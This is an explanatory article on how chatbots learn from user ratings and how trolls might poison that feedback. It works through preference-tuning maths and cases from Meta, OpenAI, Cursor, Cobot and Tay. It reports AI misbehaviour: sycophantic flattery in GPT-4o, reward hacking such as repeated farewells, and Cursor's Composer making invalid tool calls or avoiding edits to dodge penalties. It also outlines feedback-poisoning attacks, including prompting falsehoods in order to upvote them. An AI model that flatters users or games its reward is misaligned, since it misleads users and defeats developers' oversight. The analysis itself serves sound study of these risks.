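# How trolls can manipulate chatbots that learn from user ratings

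## How does a chatbot learn from its users' ratings?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Meta AI runs on a large language model, a program that works out how probable each possible reply to a prompt is and draws one according to those probabilities. Developers train the model on a huge body of text, then adjust it to make its replies useful and safe. This adjustment requires people's judgements of the replies, which traditionally came from paid workers with written guidelines. Many chat products also let users rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Some developers use these ratings to train their models, to test new versions, or both.

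Ratings cost the developer almost nothing and come from the people who use the product, but anyone who can open an account can submit them. A helper is a user who gives input and ratings in good faith. A troll is a user who deliberately gives a learning system bad input or false ratings, for instance by rating bad replies highly and good ones poorly. Researchers use the term feedback poisoning for submitting false ratings to make a model trained on them behave as the attacker wants. How much a troll can influence the model depends on how the system turns ratings into changes to the model.

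### From the click to a new version

Take one thumbs-down. A user asks for a bread recipe, the reply leaves out the yeast, and the user clicks. Nothing in the model changes. Its behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers, the weights, and the service that answers users normally only reads them. Someone else who asks for bread a minute later gets an answer from the same weights, with or without yeast. (A typed complaint does have an effect at once, but only inside that conversation, because the model reads the conversation so far before each reply.)

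Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button records more than the rating. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states on its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, states in *Is my data used for model training?* that it stores the whole conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. Anthropic excludes conversations on its business products from training by default, but treats a thumbs click as permission to use them, though the owner of a company account can turn the buttons off. Both companies say only that they may train on rated conversations, so a rating doesn't guarantee that a conversation will be used.

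Developers then filter the data. OpenAI says it first reduces the personal information in its training data, but developers publish little about what else they remove. The fullest account here is Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which describes the whole process in a working product. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to add a heart. (The paper calls this signal implicit, but it is a rating in the sense used here because users give it on purpose.) Hearts conflicted with safety because users rarely gave them to refusals, even appropriate ones. The team tried to filter out such cases with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, so it gave up on heavy filtering. It left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score later in the process to limit unsafe behavior.

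When ratings are pooled into a training set, its designers decide how much each click counts, and they can raise or lower its weight by a factor of a hundred. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, so a million ordinary messages would contain about a thousand. Han and colleagues raised the share of hearts to 10% in their training set of a million examples, which gave each heart roughly a hundred times its natural weight. They counted every reply without a heart as a no, so a thumbs-down on the bread recipe would have received the same label as no rating, as one of 900,000 zeros.

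The team used this data to build a model that predicts hearts. Its predictions served as one of three reward signals, which are numbers used in training to score how good a reply was. The helpfulness and safety signals, both learned from paid annotators, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the hearts signal had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. Retraining the chatbot took one to two days on 256 high-end processors.

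The developer then tries the new version on users in an A/B test, which assigns them at random to the old or the new version and compares the results. Meta's test put at least a million prompts through each version, and the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the lighter weight and by 28% with the heavier one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sequence of automated tests, hands-on trials by experts, safety checks, a small A/B test and then release. The company had made five major updates of this sort to its GPT-4o model in about a year. One of them, in April 2025, added thumbs data as a reward signal, and the company withdrew it within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

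So a click normally takes weeks or months to have any effect. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, is an exception. It collects users' reactions to its coding model Composer, turns them into rewards, retrains the model, runs regression tests and ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Daily Dose of DS, a tutorial site, dates that account to March 2026. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (short pieces of text), because the signal is noisy and small batches show no progress. One user's reaction is therefore a tiny part of a very large average, even on a five-hour cycle.

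### The same click as lesson, yardstick and ranking

Companies can use ratings for more than training. OpenAI also looks at the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down in its A/B tests, together with usage patterns and users' choices between two replies shown side by side. Used this way, ratings help people at the company decide which version everyone gets, but they don't change the model's weights.

Rough arithmetic suggests that a result like the one in Meta's test can depend on very few ratings. A million prompts at 0.1% yield about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% improvement amounts to roughly 97 more hearts. A hundred false hearts would have about doubled the effect if they were all in one group, or wiped it out if they were all in the other. Random assignment makes this harder, because trolls land in both groups and their false hearts will mostly cancel unless they can tell from the replies which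 version they are talking to.

Ratings can also be used to rank replies or whole models. Han and colleagues used their heart-predicting model to score ten successive chat models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. They propose blocking any release that scores worse, alongside other checks. Public leaderboards rank competing companies' models by visitors' votes. A developer who never trains on ratings may still use them to choose replies or models, so leaving ratings out of training removes only some of the ways trolls can manipulate a chatbot.

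### What users do, and what they write

Most users never rate a response, so developers also use implicit feedback, a judgement inferred from behaviour such as thanking the model, rephrasing the question or leaving. Cursor's autocomplete tool, Tab, suggests edits as a programmer types and learns from whether the programmer accepts them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training on this reward therefore teaches Tab when to show nothing. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so it can collect far more feedback this way than through a thumbs button.

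Users' behaviour has to be interpreted before a chatbot can learn from it, and even a correct interpretation can teach it the wrong lesson. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small language models that served simulated customers and retrained themselves every night on the day's apparent successes. In one experiment, a separate model used the customers' reactions to decide what had gone well. It read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it passed on were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The customers could see the conversation but not the database in which the agent should have done the job. A thumbs-up is limited in the same way, because it can't reflect information the user didn't have.

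A chatbot can also learn by imitating what users write, which is the older idea. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" for small talk. During each chat, a classifier estimated from the partner's words whether the partner was satisfied. If the partner seemed satisfied, their next message became a training example for the bot to imitate. If not, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and used the answer to learn to predict the feedback it would get. The team collected 60,000 examples of each type from paid crowdworkers and retrained the bot on these and about 131,000 examples from conversations between humans. Both types improved the bot's choice of replies.

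That system used numerical ratings only to train its satisfaction classifier, for which crowdworkers scored replies from 1 to 5. After that, the bot learned from plain conversation. Nobody inspected or cleaned the feedback, which was harmless with paid workers but would leave the bot open to trolls. The risk was limited because the bot picked its replies from a fixed set of 127,712 sentences from human conversations, so users could influence which sentence it chose but couldn't add their own words to its replies. Today's chatbots compose their own sentences, and one that imitated users' text would not have this protection. Learning from ratings differs from imitation because users are judging sentences the model wrote.

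### Reward models and RLHF

A thumbs-down applies to one reply to one prompt, and hardly anyone will send that exact prompt again. To use that rating to change how the chatbot behaves in general, the developer needs scores for replies that nobody has rated. These come from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to predict how highly people would rate a given reply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually works through such a model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe. The developer first trains the chatbot on good example replies. Next, people see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on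 the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( reward of A − reward of B ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. In the last phase, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

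The reward model is accurate only for replies like those it was trained on, so a chatbot that changes too much during this last phase will produce nonsense that scores well. To prevent this, the developer subtracts a penalty from the score based on how far the chatbot has drifted from the old model. The penalty is multiplied by a number β (beta) that the developer chooses, and a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

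Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies mostly receive ratings of single replies, such as a thumbs up or down, whereas RLHF usually requires a comparison of two replies to the same prompt. Meta got around this by training its reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Everyone else's ratings also shape the reward model, which limits the effect of a troll's few false ones, but any effect they do have extends to replies that no troll ever saw.

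### DPO and KTO

RLHF is one form of preference tuning, the general name for training that makes preferred replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. Two newer forms do without a separate reward model and apply the judgements to the chatbot directly. Both work by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the model disagrees with the ratings. And both measure how far training has moved a particular reply:

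d(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that reply to that prompt, π₀(y | x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the old model, and log is the natural logarithm. At the start of training, d is zero for every reply. It is positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

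Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It needs pairs. With y⁺ for the reply that the rater preferred and y⁻ for the other, the loss is

DPO loss = − log σ( β · d(x, y⁺) − β · d(x, y⁻) ), averaged over all pairs

with σ as above and β again governing how closely the model stays to its old self. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains on the other one. A pair that the model currently has in the wrong order pulls hardest on the weights.

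Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived from a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses, needs only single replies marked good or bad. That is exactly what a thumbs button delivers. Its loss is

KTO loss = λ · ( 1 − σ( f · β · ( d(x, y) − z ) ) ), averaged over all rated replies

The mark f is +1 for a good reply and −1 for a bad one. The reference point z is the model's average drift over the replies it now gives, so a well-rated reply has to gain more than replies in general have gained. Computing z exactly would be slow, but in practice a rough estimate from each small batch of examples is enough. The weight λ can differ between good and bad marks. If bad marks outnumber good ones ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the rarer good marks more influence by counting each one 10 to 15 times, much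 as Meta did with its hearts.

In theory, a false rating also has different effects under the two losses. Suppose that honest ratings have already made a reply much less likely, and a troll then gives it a thumbs-up. Under KTO, the troll's rating has almost no effect, because σ is nearly flat at its extremes. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage with noisy data, though the method may also ignore true but difficult examples. Under DPO, a pair like the troll's has the largest effect. Little of this applies early in training, when d is zero everywhere and every rating still affects the model.

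### How much a reward can change

How far can all this move a model? Rafailov and colleagues start from a result that gives the best possible policy, meaning the model that earns the most reward after paying the penalty for drift:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The reward of the reply is r(x, y), and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Compare two replies to one prompt and Z(x) cancels, which leaves a simple rule:

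new odds = old odds × exp( reward difference / β )

Suppose the old model gives replies A and B equally often, A's reward is 1 higher, and β is 0.5. The multiplier is exp(2), about 7.4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 7.4 to 1, and A rises from 50% to about 88%. If A instead starts at 0.1%, and all other replies share the lower reward, the same multiplier turns odds of 1 to 999 into 7.4 to 999, and A rises only to about 0.7%. A preference of the same strength therefore changes the model much less when the preferred reply starts out rare.

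The result depends heavily on β. Kongsilp used 0.1 for DPO, and Ethayarajh and colleagues give 0.1 as the usual choice for KTO, where β has a similar effect. At 0.1 the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, so the reply that started at 0.1% would end near 96% despite the penalty.

The formula describes a finished optimisation, but real training can reinforce a reply only after the model has produced it. Meta's procedure drew four replies per prompt and trained on the best one. A reply with a 0.1% chance turns up among four draws about once in 250 prompts. Likewise, users can rate only the replies they are shown. Even in the formula, a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the multiplier. Ratings therefore mainly strengthen replies that the model already gives at least occasionally.

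The starting odds also matter when raters disagree. If a share p of them prefers A, DPO at its optimum multiplies the old odds of A by (p / (1 − p)) to the power 1/β. With β at 0.5 and 60% of raters for A, the multiplier is 2.25. If A began at 20%, it ends at 36%, so the model still gives the answer the minority prefers most of the time. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved the general version of this. Because a majority of votes does not settle what a model says, trolls may fail even when they are the majority, but a minority of trolls can succeed if they favour something the model was already inclined to say.

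### What a troll can and cannot choose

A troll chooses the prompt, the rating, and, within any limits the company sets, how many accounts to send them from. Anthropic separates ratings from user IDs before using them. This is good for privacy, but any check for hundreds of ratings from one person has to happen before that step.

A troll does not control the wording of the reply, which the model writes, or the rest of the data, which includes the helpers' ratings and the paid annotators' judgements. The developer decides which ratings count, how heavily to weight them, what value to give β, and whether to do a training run at all. A troll who clicks a thousand times cannot tell whether the developer used those ratings or discarded them.

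The limit on wording is the easiest of these to get around, because users can largely determine a reply through their choice of prompt, for example by asking the chatbot to repeat a sentence. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a laboratory attack that exploits this, using prompts that get the model to produce a falsehood about half the time so that the attacker can upvote it. Strictly, the upvote only teaches the model that the falsehood was a good reply to that odd prompt, so the attack depends on the model carrying the lesson over to ordinary prompts.

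## Do users' ratings change how today's chatbots behave?

Users' ratings can change how a chatbot behaves, and one experiment on a working product measured by how much. The proper test is to train copies of one model that differ only in their use of ratings, then give them to comparable groups of users. Only a developer can do this, so the evidence varies in quality. Meta published such a test in 2025. Other developers have published before-and-after figures or explanations of something that went wrong. Almost all of this evidence concerns ordinary users rather than trolls, but it is still relevant because false ratings can affect a model only if honest ones do.

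### Meta's trial with hearts

Han and colleagues compared their two versions, which gave hearts different weights, with a baseline that ignored hearts. The three were otherwise identical, and Meta assigned users to them at random, so any difference beyond chance came from the hearts.

The heavier weight clearly had an effect. Hearts rose 28%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 19% to 37%. With the lighter weight, hearts rose 9.7%, and the interval of 0.7% to 19% only just excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial. Meta randomised users, and a user who gives hearts freely will give them on many prompts. If this clustering doubled the variance, the interval for the lighter weight would include zero, while the interval for the heavier weight would still begin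 near 15%.

The replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their average length changed by no more than 2%. Both versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a question, such as an offer of further help, about half as often as the baseline did. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The oddest change was in farewells. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. Training on these hearts raised the share of replies containing "bye" from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the lighter version and 2.8% in the heavier version. The heavier version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

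If "bye" was as common in the training data as in the baseline's replies, only a roughly estimated 1.4% of hearts went to messages that contained it. Other warm endings also attracted hearts, so the share that encouraged the model to say goodbye was larger. Still, a pattern found in a small share of the positive ratings became nearly four times as common in the model's output. Trolls would have to create a pattern like that on purpose, and Meta did not test whether they could.

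Hearts increased, but scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the lighter weight and 16% with the heavier one. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions. The model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it could do little to lower the score of a cheerful but false reply.

Meta also had thumbs data, but it chose hearts partly because they were more closely associated with whether users kept using the product. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. Because Meta chose hearts, the trial is strong evidence about hearts but only suggestive evidence about thumbs.

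### Coding tools that learn from behaviour

Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on implicit feedback rather than ratings. Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test in which, after training on users' reactions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays shrank by 10.3%. Their post gives no sample sizes, test length or margins of error, and does not specify whether the percentages are relative. These omissions matter because differences of 2% or 3% are small.

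Two faults in the reward give better evidence that the signal changed Composer's behaviour. Composer can call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it wasn't penalised for them. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It made edits less and less often until Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Users wanted neither behaviour, and Composer learned both because of the way Cursor converted users' reactions into numbers.

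For Tab, the autocomplete tool, Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2025 that a model trained on accepted and rejected suggestions made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers used the tool equally often, they accepted about as many suggestions as before. The suggestions the new model dropped were mostly ones they would have rejected, which was the aim of its reward. Jackson and colleagues did not explain how Cursor compared the two models, so a change in who used the tool, or for what, could account for part of the difference.

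User feedback can also change a product without any training. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub's rival tool, Copilot, scored each suggestion with a small filter and hid those that scored below 15%. One of the filter's 11 inputs was whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. A rejection could therefore affect whether the next suggestion appeared, but only for that programmer.

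### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user ratings helped change the model ChatGPT ran for its general users. This is the best-known case, but it is weaker evidence than Meta's trial because OpenAI changed several things at once.

The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. According to OpenAI, the updated GPT-4o flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company worried about the effect on users' mental health and on people who relied on the chatbot emotionally.

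OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. Among other changes, this one altered how feedback was used, ChatGPT's memory (what it retains about a user from earlier conversations) and the freshness of its data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

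OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Meta's published weights show that adding a new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight doesn't change. In Meta's baseline, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 out of a total of 1.0. In the heavier version, it had 0.7 out of 1.3, so its share fell from 70% to 54%. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell whether the thumbs signal had a small or large influence.

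To learn how the model would have behaved without the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have to train the same update without that signal, keep every other change, and compare the two versions. Its account reports no such comparison. Ratings may have been the main cause, or a minor one that mattered only in combination with the other changes.

OpenAI's two explanations also differ in emphasis. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs feedback as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. The longer account, published three days later, attributed the problem to a combination of changes and described the thumbs signal as newly added. Both descriptions can be true if ratings had already entered training in some other way, but OpenAI did not describe one.

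Writing from outside OpenAI, Nathan Lambert of the newsletter *Interconnects* inferred in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that the company had trained a reward model to predict thumbs and that this model had proved too easy to exploit. He argued that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. "Always" seems too strong, given that Meta's lighter weight raised hearts without visible reward hacking and with a modest loss of helpfulness. Lambert also reported that a surprising number of respected people he knew in AI thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. He disagreed and called it a simple training and evaluation error.

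Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process (it has since promised to add one). Its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it despite the testers' impressions.

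The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and the update had used these ratings as a reward in training. If users tend to give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to agree will also score well in the test. The same would be true of a fault that trolls had introduced, provided they kept voting during the test.

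OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and users' feedback had shown the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before every conversation. This softened the effect quickly because it required no retraining. On Monday, April 28, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions had contributed to the fault, but they also helped expose it. OpenAI's account does not mention trolls or coordinated voting.

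### How a narrow reward spread

A troll who rewards one kind of reply to one kind of prompt needs the effect to spread to other conversations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward whose effect spread this way, though the reward came from OpenAI's training for a personality setting and not from users.

After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI noticed the increase in November, when complaints about an overfamiliar tone led it to check for verbal tics. It did not consider the numbers alarming. With GPT-5.4 the creatures appeared even more often, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

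The Nerdy system prompt asked for playful language and could have produced some of the goblin mentions by itself, so the concentration alone doesn't prove that a reward was responsible. OpenAI therefore compared replies to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with those words higher.

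The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Mentions of the creatures remained much rarer without the prompt, but during training they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if the rate under the Nerdy prompt doubled from 10 to 20 mentions per thousand replies, a rate of 1 per thousand without it would rise to about 2.

OpenAI attributes part of the spread to the reuse of model-written text. Training rewarded playful replies, some of which mentioned goblins. Some of the model's replies were then used as examples in later training, which made the next model more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, ogres, pigeons and trolls.

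The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. The company had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning them.

By analogy, this case supports the idea that ratings given in one setting can change a chatbot's behaviour in others, and that deleting them may not be enough once the chatbot's own replies have entered later training data. The analogy is limited because OpenAI applied its personality reward systematically during training, whereas a troll's few ratings are scattered among everyone else's.

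### What developers disclose about ratings

Developers' terms differ between products, according to their help pages. OpenAI states, on a page updated in March 2026, that ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out. For organisations that build on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for software developers, OpenAI doesn't receive feedback unless the account's owner turns on sharing. If the owner does, members of the organisation see a thumbs-down button in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out models, and can choose to send the conversation so far, including any uploaded files.

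Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. It also excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, though it may include text that a user copies into the chat. When a user clicks a thumbs button, Anthropic stores the conversation along with any custom style the user had set. These rules matter to a troll who wants planted text stored with a rating, because Anthropic keeps text that is typed or pasted into the chat.

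The paper by Han and colleagues is Meta's most informative disclosure, but it reports a trial and does not establish what Meta AI uses today. Cursor describes a process that runs continually on its live products, but it has published only a simplified version of Tab's reward. Jackson and colleagues say the real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

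In writing about GPT-4o, OpenAI disclosed an unusual amount about how it trains and approves a model, but left out most of what an attacker or outside auditor would want to know. It didn't disclose how many ratings it used, how heavily it weighted them, the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down, or any method of screening out false ratings. It also didn't say whether the thumbs signal returned in later versions. OpenAI's earlier post suggests continued use in some form, since the company said it was revising how it collects and incorporates feedback to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

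### Did ChatGPT stop speaking Croatian?

According to a widely repeated anecdote, Croatian users gave GPT so many thumbs-down that it stopped speaking Croatian. *Lost in Translation*, an article from the translation company Ciklopea, relates it as "a popular story from the AI community". If true, it would be the clearest example of a group of users changing a chatbot through ratings, but it has no confirmed first-hand source and should not count as a documented incident.

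Croatian users' ratings could in theory make a chatbot stop answering in Croatian, but harsh ratings alone would not be enough. Preference tuning compares replies to the same prompt. If Croatian users rate everything more severely, the reward model will predict equally lower scores for every reply to a Croatian prompt, but the same reply will still score highest. The chatbot would switch languages only if the reward model linked the low ratings to replies written in Croatian, so that an English answer to a Croatian question scored higher. The chatbot would also already have to give such answers occasionally.

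There are simpler explanations for a chatbot's poor Croatian. Ciklopea points to the shortage of good Croatian training text and to the language's similarity to neighbouring languages, which leads models to mix their vocabulary and grammar. To confirm the story, someone at OpenAI would need to show that Croatian replies became rarer after a particular update and recovered once the company removed or corrected the ratings.

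### Does scolding a chatbot teach it anything?

Many people complain to the chatbot instead of using the rating buttons. A complaint, like any other message, at first affects only the current conversation, unless the product's memory carries something over to the next one.

Rudeness may be associated with worse results within the same conversation. TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* reports an analysis by Searchable, an AI company, of more than 8 million messages sent to AI tools over a year. The chatbot's next reply resolved the problem 35% of the time when users complained without swearing or insults, compared with 24% when they swore at the chatbot or insulted it.

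The gap is a correlation from a vendor's report, and it doesn't show that swearing made the replies worse. People are more likely to swear when a problem is hard or the chatbot has already failed several times, and those problems are less likely to get solved whatever the user types. An angry message may also include less detail about what went wrong. A fair test would send the same complaint at the same point in the same conversation, with and without the insult. In a much smaller test, TechRadar's reporter told Claude and ChatGPT that she hated them and then swore at them. She described their first answers as measured and directed at finding the problem, and Claude replied to the swearing that it "doesn't change anything". Her few prompts are too small a sample to show whether swearing affects the quality of replies.

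Anthropic's usage policy now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, and TechRadar reports that the company will enforce the ban mainly by having Claude end the conversation. It covers extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback and research.

Scolding a chatbot can affect its training only if the developer uses the logs, and the effect then depends on how the developer interprets the scolding. A system that checks for signs of dissatisfaction could treat "you useless machine" much like a thumbs-down on the previous reply. Cursor already counts dissatisfied follow-ups when it tests Composer. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, but they don't specify whether those responses include complaints. A system that doesn't check for dissatisfaction may ignore the insult or discard the conversation.

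Clicking a rating button can matter more than what a user types. Under the policy OpenAI describes, a user who has opted out of training can insult ChatGPT without adding anything to the training data. If the same user then clicks thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation, including the insults.

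## What have trolls done to chatbots that learn in public?

Trolls have made at least one famous chatbot post abuse, but there seems to be no confirmed case of trolls corrupting a large chatbot through false ratings. A hostile user can give false ratings, write text that the system later imitates, or tell the system to repeat a sentence, which doesn't change the model. News stories often describe all three as "teaching" the bot, so it helps to check what the users did in each case and whether the model changed.

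### Cobot and its most devoted trainer

A chat program was learning from the public's ratings as early as 2000. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program the researchers connected to LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people type what their characters say and do. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people.

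Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, introduce two users to each other, comment on the mood of the room, raise sports or politics in one of four ways, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a LambdaMOO word game in which someone announced a feeling, such as being tired of Monica Lewinsky, and everyone who shared it joined in. Any user could type a command to reward or punish Cobot, which applied the feedback to its latest action. Users could also hug or spank Cobot, which counted as a weaker reward or punishment.

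Ratings could change how often Cobot took each of its nine actions, but they couldn't add new ones. However, Cobot built its roll calls from words in the recent conversation. In principle, a troll could have typed an insult, waited for Cobot to turn it into a roll call, and then rewarded Cobot for it. Isbell and colleagues don't report anyone doing this.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, so at most about 5% of its actions drew any feedback. Most people soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback 20 times or fewer. One person, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times, nearly 19% of the total.

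Cobot learned almost no preference for most users, because they gave too little feedback or showed no consistent taste. For User M, it learned to choose a roll call 99% of the time, compared with 22% if it had picked at random. A few dozen consistent ratings could noticeably change the program's behaviour. User S gave feedback only 69 times, but that raised the probability of comments about the room from 11% to 38%.

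The change applied mainly when that user was around. Isbell and colleagues expected a few people to do much of the training and didn't want them to dominate, so Cobot learned separate preferences for each user and combined those of whoever was in the room. It shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M arrived and went back to a more even mix when M left. A chatbot that uses the same weights for everyone lacks this protection. If Cobot had pooled all its feedback, nearly a fifth would have come from one person.

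Cobot's average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attributed this to the novelty wearing off and to satisfied users no longer giving feedback, rather than to failed learning, which would be the usual explanation. Users M and S both rated Cobot less often as it learned what they liked. This pattern could help a persistent troll on a system that pools its ratings, because the troll's share of the feedback grows as satisfied users stop rating.

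### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Tay imitated the casual style of a young American woman and replied to anyone who wrote to it. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist, sexist or antisemitic.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a critical oversight for this one. Microsoft didn't disclose the vulnerability. Its closest further explanation came from a spokesperson in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, who attributed the tweets to users' efforts "to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

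Tay produced some of the tweets by repeating what users had written, at their request, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). It isn't publicly known whether Microsoft had built in this ability or Tay had picked it up from users. Because this happened on Twitter rather than in a private chat, the repeated words appeared in public under the name of a Microsoft product.

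Other tweets were Tay's own. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) reports that Tay's website had promised "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so one user's abuse may have changed its replies to others. But the answer could also have come from the text Microsoft originally used to build Tay, or from earlier messages in the same conversation. Microsoft could have tested this by using accounts with no history to put the same questions to copies of Tay from before and after the attack. It is not known to have published such a comparison.

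Tay is not known to have been corrupted through ratings. Microsoft's explanations mention a coordinated attack and Tay's comments, and there is no public evidence that Tay learned from likes or any other mark of approval. The episode is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot within hours of its launch, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what false ratings can do.

### BlenderBot 3 and its rude users

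Meta's researchers had Tay in mind when they put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot for open-ended conversation, on a public website for American adults in August 2022. They planned to train it on its conversations, but only in large batches, so a troll who insulted it in the afternoon couldn't change its replies to other people that evening (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons such as "off topic" or "rude".

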